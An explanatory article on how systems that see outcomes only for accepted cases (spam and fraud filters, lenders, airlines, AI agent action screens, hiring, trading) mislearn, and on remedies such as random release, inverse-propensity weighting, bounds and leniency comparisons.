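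When some rule is always right, doing without randomness raises the bound on mistakes only a little. Chase and Mehalel's bound is of order √(*LT* log *T*), compared with √(*LT*) for random learners. The gap is wider when even the best rule makes mistakes. If it makes *k* of them, then on the harder problems a random learner's total grows roughly like *k* + √*T* and a deterministic one's like √(*kT*). With a million apples and *k* at 1,000, that is about 2,000 mistakes against 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The deterministic learner makes more because an opponent can work out in advance which apples it will taste. Spammers may be able to do the same with a filter that samples its rejects on a fixed schedule.

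Choosing the order of the cases helps with some problems. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) consider an employer who has all the applications at the start and decides whom to interview next. They found that, with *n* cases and a rule that is always right, the number of mistakes can follow four patterns: it stays constant, grows slowly (at most logarithmically), grows as about √*n*, or grows in proportion to *n*. By their criteria, the search for one good kind among infinitely many stays in the √*n* group, so an employer searching for rare talent still makes about √*n* mistakes even with full control over the order.

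### What happened with real spam filters

These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence of cases, and ordinary mail is usually easier to filter. In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), D. Sculley tested several methods, with spam filtering as a main example, and found that one-sided feedback could severely impair classical learners such as the Perceptron, an early algorithm that adjusts its weights only after a mistake. A Perceptron spam filter gets feedback only on the messages it delivers, so the only mistakes it can correct are delivered spam, and every correction makes it more likely to block mail.

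The apple-tasting conversion fixed this but often requested more labels than it needed. Sculley got better results from an active-learning method that requests labels selectively and, to his surprise, from unmodified margin-based learners. These also adjust their weights after correct decisions that were close to the threshold, so a good message that only just got through makes the filter more lenient towards similar mail. This happens without deliberate experiment, but it does not help a sender whose mail scores far below the threshold. The experiments are almost twenty years old and compared much simpler filters than today's, but they still suggest that a worst-case bound alone is a poor basis for choosing a method.

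### Lost sales and airline seats

The same problem arises when a system predicts a quantity. If a shop stocks 50 loaves and 70 customers want one, the till records 50 sales. Statisticians call such demand data censored. The shop at least knows that it sold out, so demand was 50 or more, but a mail filter has no such information about a deleted message.

Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, study this problem for companies that reserve computing capacity to run AI models. When a company reserves too little, it sees only that it hit the limit. They consider a forecaster who ignores the periods when capacity ran out and fits average demand to a mixture of old, complete data and new data from the remaining periods. If *D* is demand, *A* is the capacity and *ρ* is the weight on new data, the new estimate is

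(1 − *ρ*)E[*D*] + *ρ*E[*D* | *D* ≤ *A*]

The second average covers only periods when demand fitted within capacity. True average demand also includes periods when demand exceeded capacity, so it must be higher than the second average. The mixture is therefore too low as well, and even a forecaster who starts with the right average will revise it downwards.

An example gives an idea of how far the estimate will fall, which the proof doesn't establish. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the company sets capacity to its estimate of average demand, starting from the correct value of 50. In the periods when demand fits within capacity, it averages half the capacity. If the company weights old and new data equally, its next estimates are 37.5, 34.4 and 33.6, and they settle at 33.3. The loop gain is 0.25, so the initial error of 12.5 grows to 12.5/(1 − 0.25), or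 16.7. If the company uses only new data, the estimate halves every round and approaches zero. Old data slow the fall and can stop it, but they don't remove the error, and they become less useful as real demand changes.

Recording sold-out periods at the amount sold doesn't solve the problem either. If each estimate uses only new data, the estimates in this example fall from 50 to 37.5, 30.5 and 25.8, and continue towards zero. A company that reserves far more than the average will rarely hit its limit, so its estimates will drift much less, but it pays for idle machines.

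Airlines face a more complicated version because their customers can switch between products. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. Some passengers would pay the full fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can. When the airline offers more cheap seats, these passengers take them and full-fare sales fall. The airline concludes that fewer people want full-fare tickets, so it reserves fewer full-fare seats and offers even more cheap ones.

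In an earlier abstract with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) used the example of a flight with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a cheap fare of 0.7. On average, 50 passengers who will buy only cheap tickets arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who will buy only full-fare tickets. The manager follows Littlewood's rule, a standard formula, and reserves seats for full-fare sales as long as the chance of selling the next one at full fare is at least 0.7, the ratio of the two fares. The manager wrongly believes that there are no flexible passengers and that 75 people on average want full-fare tickets, and so reserves 70 seats, when the best number is 95.

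Those assumptions imply an average revenue of about 96 per flight with 95 reserved seats and about 91 with 70, so the wrong model costs the airline only about 5% if the manager never updates the number of reserved seats. But when the manager updated it from observed sales, it fell to zero in all ten simulated runs. That is the worst possible value, with an average revenue of about 71. Once the cheap seats on a flight have sold out, full-fare sales can't exceed the number of seats reserved for them, so sales on most flights gave the manager no reason to reserve more.

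Kleywegt and colleagues also consider a manager who somehow counts the customers turned away from a full flight. Counting them corrects for the sell-out but still misses the flexible passengers who bought cheap tickets. The simulation shows that updating a model on observed sales can make it worse than never updating it. It used one invented flight, so it doesn't show how much money real airlines lose this way. The paper's abstract does report that some practitioners knew of the effect.

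### Agents that screen their own actions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or calling other software. It can have the same problem without any outside filter. Running an action takes time and money, so developers may add a cheap model that scores candidate actions and lets the agent carry out only the promising ones. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue for this design in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* In their version, the cheap model learns from the outcomes of the actions that run, but the suppressed actions produce no outcomes to learn from.

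Suppose a coding agent's search tool fails twice because of a network fault, and the filter learns to score it below the cut-off. The agent stops calling the tool, so no new results can correct the score once the fault is gone. The agent may also change. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a candidate action depends on the current state of the model that executes it, so it changes with every update. An action that failed because last month's model carried it out badly might work well now, but the agent won't try it if the filter still rejects it.

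The usual measure of efficiency, value per unit of resources used, can hide the loss of useful actions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate actions are useful, each action takes one unit of resources to run, each useful one produces one unit of value, and screening takes no resources. Running everything scores 0.1. A perfect screen runs only the 100 useful actions and scores 1. A screen that runs only 40 of the useful actions also scores 1, although the agent now gets less than half of the available value. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting value per candidate screened, which is 0.1 for the perfect screen and 0.04 for the stricter one. But if this figure falls, an operator can't tell whether the screen has become too strict or the candidates have become worse unless some suppressed actions run anyway. Their design includes a small audit sample of suppressed actions for this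 purpose.

They would also relax the screen when the cheap model is poorly calibrated or faces unfamiliar cases, and when the developers may have defined "useful" wrongly. A wrong definition could lead the screen to suppress the actions that would expose the error. The paper is mainly an argument for screening, and it doesn't measure how often deployed agents get stuck in this way. Running a suppressed web search to check the screen's decision costs almost nothing, but nobody should run a suppressed command that deletes a customer's database for the same purpose.

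## Finding out what happened to rejected cases

An operator can learn how rejected cases would have turned out by letting a few through. In random release, a computer picks these cases by chance, using probabilities the operator sets, so that they fairly represent the rest. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, published in 2018, explains how the online payments company Stripe used this method in its card-fraud filter.

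### Releasing a known share of rejects

The operator first chooses a propensity for every score, which here means the probability that the filter lets the payment through. Each payment then goes through five steps:

1. The model gives the payment a score from 0 to 100, and a rule turns the score into an intended action. In Manapat's example, the rule blocks everything above 50.
2. The system looks up the propensity. It is 1 for payments the filter would accept anyway and, say, 0.05 for the others.
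3. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and lets the payment through if the number is below the propensity.
4. The system logs the score, the propensity, the intended action and the actual action.
5. When the outcome arrives, the operator gives the payment a weight of 1 divided by its propensity.

A released payment with a propensity of 0.05 therefore has a weight of 20. Each fraud above the threshold has a one-in-20 chance of entering the data and counts 20 times if it does, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting. Because fraud reports arrive late, Manapat waits about 60 days before treating a payment's outcome as known.

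He illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Of 1,000,000 payments, 900,000 score below 50, and 10,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. The filter releases 5% of them, or 5,000, and 4,000 of these are fraudulent. Each released payment has a weight of 20, so the 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. Precision, the share of would-be rejects that are fraudulent, is 80,000/100,000, or 0.80. Recall, the share of all fraud that scores above the threshold, is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. The other 1,000 released payments are good and represent 20,000 false rejections, about 2.2% of all good payments. Without the release, the operator would know only that recall was between 0 and 0.91.

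These figures are for a filter that blocks everything above 50. While the release is running, the filter stops only 76,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 84%.

The operator can also use the log to test thresholds that the filter has never used. Manapat gives a smaller example of four payments with known outcomes. Two scored below 50, one good and one fraudulent, and each has a weight of 1. The other two are a good payment that scored just above 50, with a weight of 4, and a fraudulent one that scored 65, with a weight of 5. Blocking above 50 would stop payments with a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 0.56. Recall is 0.83, because the total weight of fraud is 6. Blocking only above 62 would raise precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged. The operator can evaluate any number of new models with one release log, provided that each decision can be judged on its own, whereas an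 ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that ran.

### How many cases to release

The figure of 80,000 frauds is an estimate. The operator knows that 100,000 payments scored above 50, so only the share of fraud among them is uncertain. With *n* released payments, the standard error of the estimated number is

100,000 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

| Release rate | Payments released | Frauds let through | Standard error of the 80,000 | 95% range for recall |
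|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | about 570 | 0.888 to 0.890 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | about 1,260 | 0.886 to 0.892 |
| 0.25% | 250 | 200 | about 2,530 | 0.882 to 0.895 |

Cutting the release rate from 5% to 1% prevents 3,200 frauds and makes the standard error only 2.2 times as large. Even 0.25% would be enough to estimate overall recall here, but small groups need a higher rate. If 500 of the blocked payments went to ticket sellers, a 5% release would produce about 25 outcomes, and the standard error of the fraud share among them would be 8 percentage points.

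The formula assumes that the operator estimates the fraud share and multiplies it by the known 100,000. Multiplying the number of released frauds by 20 is less accurate if the system draws a random number for each payment, because the number of releases then also varies by chance. The standard error at 5% rises to about 1,230 with this method.

### Which cases to release

Manapat imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud let through on purpose. Letting through a flat 5% of rejected payments would spend much of that money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends spending most of it near the threshold, where the model is least certain and where payments would be treated differently if the operator moved the threshold.

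A short calculation shows roughly how steeply the propensity should fall. Suppose a share *r* of payments at some score are fraudulent and each fraud costs the same. With a propensity of *p*, each payment adds about *r*(1 − *r*)/*p* to the variance of the estimated total and *rp* to the expected number of frauds let through. If that expected number is fixed, the variance is smallest when *p* is proportional to √(1 − *r*). An operator that releases 10% of payments at a score where half are fraudulent should therefore release about 1.4% at a score where 99% are.

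Stripe's first attempt to track precision and recall over a rolling 90 days produced figures that jumped about. If a filter releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate jumps when that payment enters the 90-day window and again when it leaves. If the operator adds up the weights, one fraud with a propensity of one in 10,000 contributes as much variance as about 530 frauds with a propensity of 5%. Setting a minimum propensity prevents this but lets through a few more obvious frauds.

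The system should also draw one random number for each independent event, which may include several payments. A thief whose card fails often tries again. If the filter released each attempt separately with a propensity of 5%, a thief who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat therefore suggests releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together. He computes error bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from the log at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating precision and recall, and doing this about 1,000 times. If sessions are the independent events, the operator should draw whole sessions rather than individual rows.

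### Retraining with released cases

Manapat also describes a fraud filter that its operator retrained without released cases. The team trained a model on payments from the first nine months of 2013, tested it on October's payments and started blocking at the end of the year. A year later the team repeated the procedure with the same features and algorithm, but the second model did much worse on the test data and in production. Manapat's explanation is that the first model had been blocking payments all year, and those payments had no outcomes to learn from. Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt, but says this wasn't the reason for such a large drop.

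In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, he points out that the old model also determines which kinds of fraud remain in the data. Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 frauds with stolen card numbers and 1,000 with hijacked accounts, and the old model blocks 900 of the stolen-card frauds and 200 of the account frauds. The next training set then contains 100 stolen-card frauds and 800 account frauds. A model trained on it will concentrate on hijacked accounts, and if it replaces the old one, stolen cards may start to work again. If 5% of the blocked transactions are let through instead, the data gains about 45 stolen-card frauds and 10 account frauds. Counting each of these 20 times brings both totals back to about 1,000.

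The missing cases distort testing as well as training. The old model removed the frauds that were easiest to recognize, so the new model was tested on harder cases than the old one had been. Manapat gives no figures for the drop, so we can't tell from his account how much the missing outcomes reduced accuracy.

Random release also makes wrong blocks temporary. Suppose the sender filter described earlier releases 5% of blocked mail and unblocks a type when its counts of spam and good mail are equal again. For a type whose mail is 20% spam, each released message reduces the surplus of spam by 0.6 on average (0.8 − 0.2), so removing a surplus of one takes an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, released messages. That takes about 33 arriving messages at a 5% release rate and 167 at 1%. A blocked type with 80% spam has a one-in-four chance of being unblocked too, but the filter soon blocks it again.

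### What release costs

Random release lets through cases the operator believes are bad, and other people may bear the loss. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the shop usually has to return the money, so an operator that releases payments to improve its own filter ought to compensate the shops. If the average fraud in Manapat's example cost $50, his $10,000 budget would cover 200 frauds, the number in the last row of the table. Cost is therefore a reason to release fewer card payments, but not to stop releasing them altogether.

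False rejections also cost money, and an operator that never releases any rejected payments can't tell how much. According to Stripe's undated engineering article *How we built it*, the company's filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The article doesn't explain how Stripe measured the 0.1%. If both figures are right and the fraud rate includes blocked fraud, the filter blocks about as many good payments as there are fraudulent ones, so roughly half or more of the payments it blocks are good.

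Releasing rejected cases is harder to justify when it could hurt people than when it only loses money. No court should free a defendant it thinks will kill someone just to improve a risk score. But an operator can exempt the most dangerous cases and still learn a lot. Suppose a fraud system gives 100,000 payments high scores and misses 10,000 fraudulent ones. The operator considers 10,000 of the high-scoring payments too risky to release, and estimates from releases among the other 90,000 that 70,000 of them are fraudulent. Recall is 70,000/80,000, or 0.875, if all the exempt payments are good, and 80,000/90,000, or 0.889, if all are fraudulent. Precision is less certain, between 0.70 and 0.80.

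### Quarantine and human review

A mail filter can move suspicious messages to a separate folder instead of deleting them. Recipients then recover some of the good ones, with little risk to anybody. But people mostly search for mail they were expecting, so a first message from a stranger may stay there unread, and the operator can't assume that an untouched message is spam. If recipients recover 30 messages but would notice only a quarter of the good ones, the folder held 120 good messages. Asking recipients to label a random sample of the folder would avoid this bias. Holding cases back doesn't help a lender, because a loan that was never made has no repayment record.

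Human reviewers can judge cases that the operator considers too risky to release. Stripe's product includes a queue where people review payments of intermediate risk. An operator who reviews only those payments learns nothing about the ones with the highest scores, and reviewers who can see the model's score may simply agree with it. A reviewer's opinion may also differ from the outcome. Suppose reviewers mistake 10% of frauds for good payments and 10% of good payments for frauds. In a sample that is 80% fraudulent, they will call 74% fraudulent, and reviewing a larger sample won't correct the error.

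Releasing a small random sample of payments can correct the reviewers' estimate. If the reviewers also judge these payments before the outcomes arrive, the operator can measure how often they are wrong in each direction and calculate the corrected share: (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. The operator could release a few hundred payments and have people review thousands more. This assumes that reviewers make the same kinds of mistakes on payments that are never released.

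### Appeals

Appeals produce far more data, but only about the cases people choose to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and calculates that they reversed their decisions at least in part in 39% of complaints (17.7 million of 45.3 million).

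Neither figure is the error rate for all decisions. Suppose people whose content followed the rules are *k* times as likely to appeal as people whose content broke them, and that the platform decides every appeal correctly. The odds that an appealed decision was wrong are then *k* times the odds for all decisions. With a reversal rate of 30%, the overall error rate is 30% if *k* is 1, 12.5% if *k* is 3, and 46% if *k* is one half. The platform can't work out *k* from the appeals data. To estimate it, the platform would have to review a random sample of all its decisions, which would give the error rate directly.

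If the platforms were right to reverse almost 50 million decisions, they had made at least that many mistakes. But the figures come from the platforms, and Maynard notes that TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms and regulators discussed data quality and inconsistencies in this reporting.

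Independent bodies hear some further appeals. In the first half of 2025 they handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These cases are an even more selective group. Hughes (2026), who runs one of the bodies, recalls in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that most people in the EU didn't know the bodies existed when the first ones opened in 2024. His own received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that the fees reward quantity rather than quality, because users currently pay nothing and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

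Appeals help correct individual mistakes and uncover new kinds of error, but they are a poor measure of how common errors are. A filter retrained on successful appeals will mostly learn about people who knew of the decision and had time to contest it. If a filter deletes a message without notifying the sender, the sender can't appeal.

### Bounds when nothing can be released

Some operators can't accept any of the cases they would normally reject to see how they turn out. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, accepts 600 and records 60 defaults. The default rate across all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 6% (60/1,000), if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 46% (460/1,000), if all of them would have defaulted. The lender can't narrow this range from the data without further assumptions.

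A lender that believes its past decisions were at least somewhat sensible can assume that rejected applicants were no less likely to default than accepted ones. Accepted applicants defaulted 10% of the time, so at least 40 of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and the lower limit rises to 10%. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) builds scores for deciding who should be treated first. It makes a similar assumption, that past decisions were on average no worse than the recorded information alone would explain, because the people who made them may have known something relevant that nobody recorded. Users can also reverse or drop this assumption.

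*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how much the hidden outcomes can differ from the observed ones. The analyst chooses a number Γ and assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of default for hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for observed cases. In the lending example, if all applicants are treated as alike, the observed odds are 60 to 540, or 1/9. With Γ at 2, the odds for rejected applicants lie between 1/18 and 2/9, so between 5.3% and 18.2% of them would have defaulted.

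| Assumption about the 400 rejected applicants | Overall default rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| They default at least as often as accepted applicants | 10% to 46% |
| Their odds of default are within a factor of 5 | 6.9% to 20.3% |
| Their odds of default are within a factor of 2 | 8.1% to 13.3% |
| They default exactly as often | 10% |

The narrower ranges come entirely from the assumptions. The lender's own records are consistent with any value of Γ, so the value has to come from knowledge of the business or from additional outcome data. An honest analyst would report the range for several values of Γ and how large Γ must be before the decision changes.

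Hidden outcomes can also make it impossible to decide which of two models is better. Mansouri imagines a population in which a quarter of the outcomes are known, and half of these are defaults. A model that always predicts repayment and one that always predicts default then look equally good, because each is wrong on half the known cases. If everyone whose outcome is hidden would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second is wrong for 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed.

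But in some cases the data can justify a change without any assumption about the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a test that can detect when an existing algorithm is needlessly inaccurate or unfair. When an algorithm fails the test, the paper constructs a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The result applies only to particular measures of accuracy and fairness, and the draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

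### Filling in rejected borrowers' outcomes

Lenders often try to fill in the missing outcomes, which is called reject inference in credit scoring. One method is to predict each rejected applicant's outcome with a model trained on accepted ones. This makes the dataset larger but adds no information about rejected applicants. In the example above, it gives an overall default rate of 10%, as if rejected applicants defaulted at the same rate as accepted ones. If the lender then retrains on these predictions, the new model reproduces any error in them in full, so the loop gain is 1 for types of applicant the lender never accepts. Counting every rejected applicant as a default gives 46%, the highest possible rate, and trains the next model to repeat the old rejections.

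Records from other lenders contain new information, because a rejected applicant may have borrowed elsewhere and a credit bureau may know whether that loan was repaid. But applicants who got a loan elsewhere are probably better risks than those whom every lender refused, and they may have paid a different interest rate from the one the first lender would have charged.

If such records cost money, a lender should get the most informative ones first. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by multiplying the uncertainty of each outcome by how much it would change the measured loss, then dividing by the cost of finding out. The approach focuses on a model's largest errors. In experiments with real loans, Mansouri hid some known repayment outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Using this rule to choose which outcomes to recover removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about large errors,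 compared with 16% for choosing at random. The calculation treats the outcomes for each recovered type of case as known, so a lender that buys only a few records of each type will still have sampling error.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, some are more lenient than others, and chance may determine which of them decides a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used such differences in leniency between judges to study bail decisions.

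Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge frees 900, of whom 90 fail to return for trial. The strict judge frees 700, of whom 50 fail to return. Because the groups are alike apart from chance, the lenient judge's 200 extra releases account for the 40 extra failures, a rate of 20%. The strict judge's records contain no outcomes for such defendants because that judge jailed them. We can't tell from either judge's records how many of the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have failed to return, so the failure rate if all 1,000 were released lies between 9% and 19%.

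The analyst can also use this comparison to test a model. The model picks which 200 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants to detain, based on predicted risk. The court already knows the outcomes for all 900. If fewer than 50 of the remaining 700 failed to return, combining the lenient judge's decisions with the model's would have led to fewer failures than the strict judge's decisions, with the same number of people released.

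This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- The assignment is really random, so that one judge doesn't receive harder cases.
- The lenient judge would free everyone whom the strict judge would free. If one is hard on drug cases and the other on violence, the two released groups differ in both directions, and subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the extra 200.
- The judge affects the outcome only by freeing or jailing the defendant. If the lenient judge also sends reminders about court dates, the comparison mixes the two effects.

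It also needs many cases. With 1,000 defendants per judge, the 95% range for the 20% is roughly 9% to 31%.

The operator of a single automated filter has to create lenient and strict versions of it to compare. A bank could apply a threshold of 50 to a randomly chosen half of its payments and 60 to the other half. Payments scoring between 50 and 60 would then be released at random with a propensity of 0.5.

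### Hidden information and a hiring study

Past decision-makers may have acted on information that is missing from the data. If a judge jails defendants who make threats in court, and nobody records the threats, the freed defendants will be safer than jailed ones with identical records. A model trained on the freed group will underestimate the risk posed by the jailed group. Liu and colleagues cite Rambachan and colleagues (2025), who derive bounds on a model's performance under various assumptions about such hidden information.

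Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) faced this problem in *Hiring as Exploration*, a study of how a large American company chose people to interview. The company received 88,666 applications for business and data jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from their online applications alone, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

The researchers trained two algorithms on 2,617 applicants whom the company had interviewed before 2018. They then had the algorithms choose among 39,947 later applicants, updating both after every 100. One, a conventional algorithm, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other, an exploring algorithm, also gave a bonus to applicants unlike those in its training data, since it had the most to learn from them.

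| | Recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of applicants chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share hired (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms appear to have chosen much better than the recruiters did. Compared with the conventional algorithm, exploring lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points and produced a far more diverse group.

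The company never used either algorithm, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how many of each algorithm's picks the company would have hired. They used inverse-propensity weighting, estimating each applicant's chance of an interview from the recruiters' past decisions because interviews hadn't been assigned at random. This works only if the recruiters didn't act on information missing from the data. For example, if an algorithm picks 50 theatre graduates and recruiters interviewed only the five best, weighting those five will make the other 45 look better than they are.

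Li and colleagues have two good arguments that this wasn't a serious problem. Recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardized information in the data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters had been good at spotting hidden quality, the strict ones should have chosen better people. But the company was no more likely to hire the applicants they chose than those chosen by lenient recruiters. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those the algorithms rated highly were more likely to be hired.

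These results suggest that rejected cases may be better than accepted ones. Among the applicants the company interviewed, those who most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were, if anything, slightly less likely to be hired. Li and colleagues also criticize hiring software that records every applicant who wasn't interviewed as a failure, because this treats the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality.

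The study has some weaknesses. The algorithms could learn only from applicants whom both they and the recruiters had chosen, so they received less information than they would have in real use. Li and colleagues measured quality mainly by whether the company hired someone, which depends on managers who may have their own biases. They had job performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. A live trial that randomly assigned applicants to recruiters or algorithms would provide much stronger evidence.

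The exploring algorithm also doesn't replace random release. At any moment, each applicant's probability of being picked is either 1 or 0, so nobody can reweight the applicants it picked to represent those it rejected. A company using it could still interview a small random share of the rejected applicants. Every applicant would then have a known, nonzero chance of an interview, which the company could use to evaluate its next algorithm.

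## Measuring how a trader's orders move the price it predicts

Unlike a lender that rejects an applicant, a trader sees what happens after every decision. But whenever it trades, the price it sees includes the effect of its own orders. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) defines market impact as the difference between the price change that occurred and the one that would have occurred if the trader had stayed out. Nobody can observe the second price change, so a trader has to estimate it to find out whether its forecasts are accurate.

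### Why buying raises the price

Most exchanges keep an order book, which is a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order names the worst price the trader will accept and can wait in the book until somebody takes it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give a sample book with these offers to sell:

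| Price asked | Shares on offer |
|---|---|
| $585.94 | 200 |
| $585.98 | 200 |
| $586.10 | 200 |
| $586.89 | 300 |
| $586.95 | 50 |

The highest offer to buy is $585.33, so the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and sell, is $585.635. A market order to buy 500 shares takes all the shares for sale at the two lowest prices and half of those at the third. The lowest remaining offer to sell is then $586.10, which raises the mid-price by 8 cents. An order for 600 shares takes all the shares at the third price too, and raises the mid-price by 47.5 cents.

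Traders therefore split large orders. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, found that the shares available at the best price typically amount to only about 0.01% of a day's trading in Tokyo's most liquid shares. A trader that wants to buy 0.5% of the day's volume needs 50 times as much, so it sends a series of small child orders, together called a metaorder, and new sellers can arrive in between. Splitting also makes the buyer's plans harder to notice. In the Tokyo data, a metaorder of 0.01% of daily volume took about 200 seconds and one of 10% took about 90 minutes. Traders usually bought or sold at a steady rate.

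### The square-root law

Splitting an order doesn't remove its impact. On average, a metaorder moves the price by about

*I* = *cσ*√(*Q*/*V*)

where *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the day's trading volume, *σ* is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily price changes) and *c* is a constant near 1. If *c* is 1 and volatility is 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by 0.2%. Buying 4% raises it by 0.4%, so an order four times as large has only twice the impact.

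The formula doesn't include the time the order takes. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of all trading while it runs and the other 1%. In simple models with the right square-root shape, the second, faster order has √10, or about 3.2, times the impact of the first. Real orders show no such difference, so a trader saves less by slowing down than it might expect.

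The law describes averages, so the price may well fall after a particular purchase. Most of the evidence comes from orders below about 10% of daily volume.

### How large an order a forecast can support

Suppose a program correctly forecasts that a share will rise by 0.15% without its help. Volatility is 2%, *c* is 1, the program buys at a steady rate, and we ignore the cost of selling later. Let *x* be the order's share of daily volume. When the program has completed a fraction *u* of the order, it has pushed the price up by *cσ*√(*ux*). Averaging this over the whole order gives

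average cost = *cσ*√*x* ∫₀¹ √*u* d*u* = ⅔*cσ*√*x*

The average cost is two thirds of the final impact because the program buys the early shares more cheaply. The trade breaks even when this cost equals the forecast gain:

⅔ × 0.02 × √*x* = 0.0015, so √*x* = 0.1125 and *x* ≈ 1.27%

The most profitable order is smaller. As a fraction of the value of the day's trading, profit is

*P*(*x*) = 0.0015*x* − ⅔ × 0.02 × *x*^(3/2)

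Its slope is 0.0015 − 0.02√*x*, which is zero when √*x* is 0.075, or *x* is about 0.56%. At that size the final impact is 0.15%, so the extra cost of the last share equals the program's expected gain on it.

If $1 billion of the share changes hands each day, the results are:

| Share of daily volume | Average cost | Profit | Profit if the order had no impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.042% | $1,080 | $1,500 |
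| 0.56% | 0.10% | $2,810 | $8,440 |
| 1% | 0.133% | $1,670 | $15,000 |
| 1.27% | 0.15% | $0 | $18,980 |
| 2% | 0.189% | −$7,710 | $30,000 |

The break-even size is proportional to 1/*c*², so a modest error in *c* can be expensive. If *c* is really 1.5, the trade breaks even at 0.56% of daily volume, and a program that chose its order size assuming *c* was 1 makes no profit.

### Evidence from Tokyo and from Apple shares

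The best evidence for the law comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, whose operator gave researchers records that identify trading accounts by code. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, analysed all trading accounts from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated consecutive market orders as one metaorder if the same trader sent them in the same direction on the same day, and kept only metaorders that took more than 60 seconds. They divided each metaorder's size by the day's volume and its price change by the day's price range, and fitted a power law to each liquid stock. They counted stocks separately before and after a change to the trading system, which gave 2,299 estimates.

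The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across stocks. Sato and Kanazawa then simulated impacts with an exponent of exactly 0.5 and analysed them in the same way. The average was again 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so limited data could explain the shortfall from 0.5 and most of the differences between stocks. When they fitted the law separately to each of 1,293 active traders, the average exponent was 0.493. Earlier studies, many of which used one firm's own orders, had found exponents between 0.4 and 0.7.

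Sato and Kanazawa found that the constant *c* averaged 0.842 across stocks, but they measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. For a random walk, this gap averages about 1.6 standard deviations, so their figure corresponds to a *c* of about 1.3 in the worked example. With that value, the break-even size would be about 0.7% of daily volume instead of 1.27%.

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares using 178 days of Nasdaq order data from December 2024 to August 2025. The data don't identify traders, so Vasaikar divided each day into 30-second intervals, marked each as mainly buying or mainly selling, and treated runs of at least 60 seconds on the same side as metaorders. The first 20 days produced 1,012 of them. With the exponent fixed at 0.5, *c* was 0.69. A run of purchases usually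 includes orders from several traders, so Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34. Halving *c* in this way would by itself make the break-even size four times as large.

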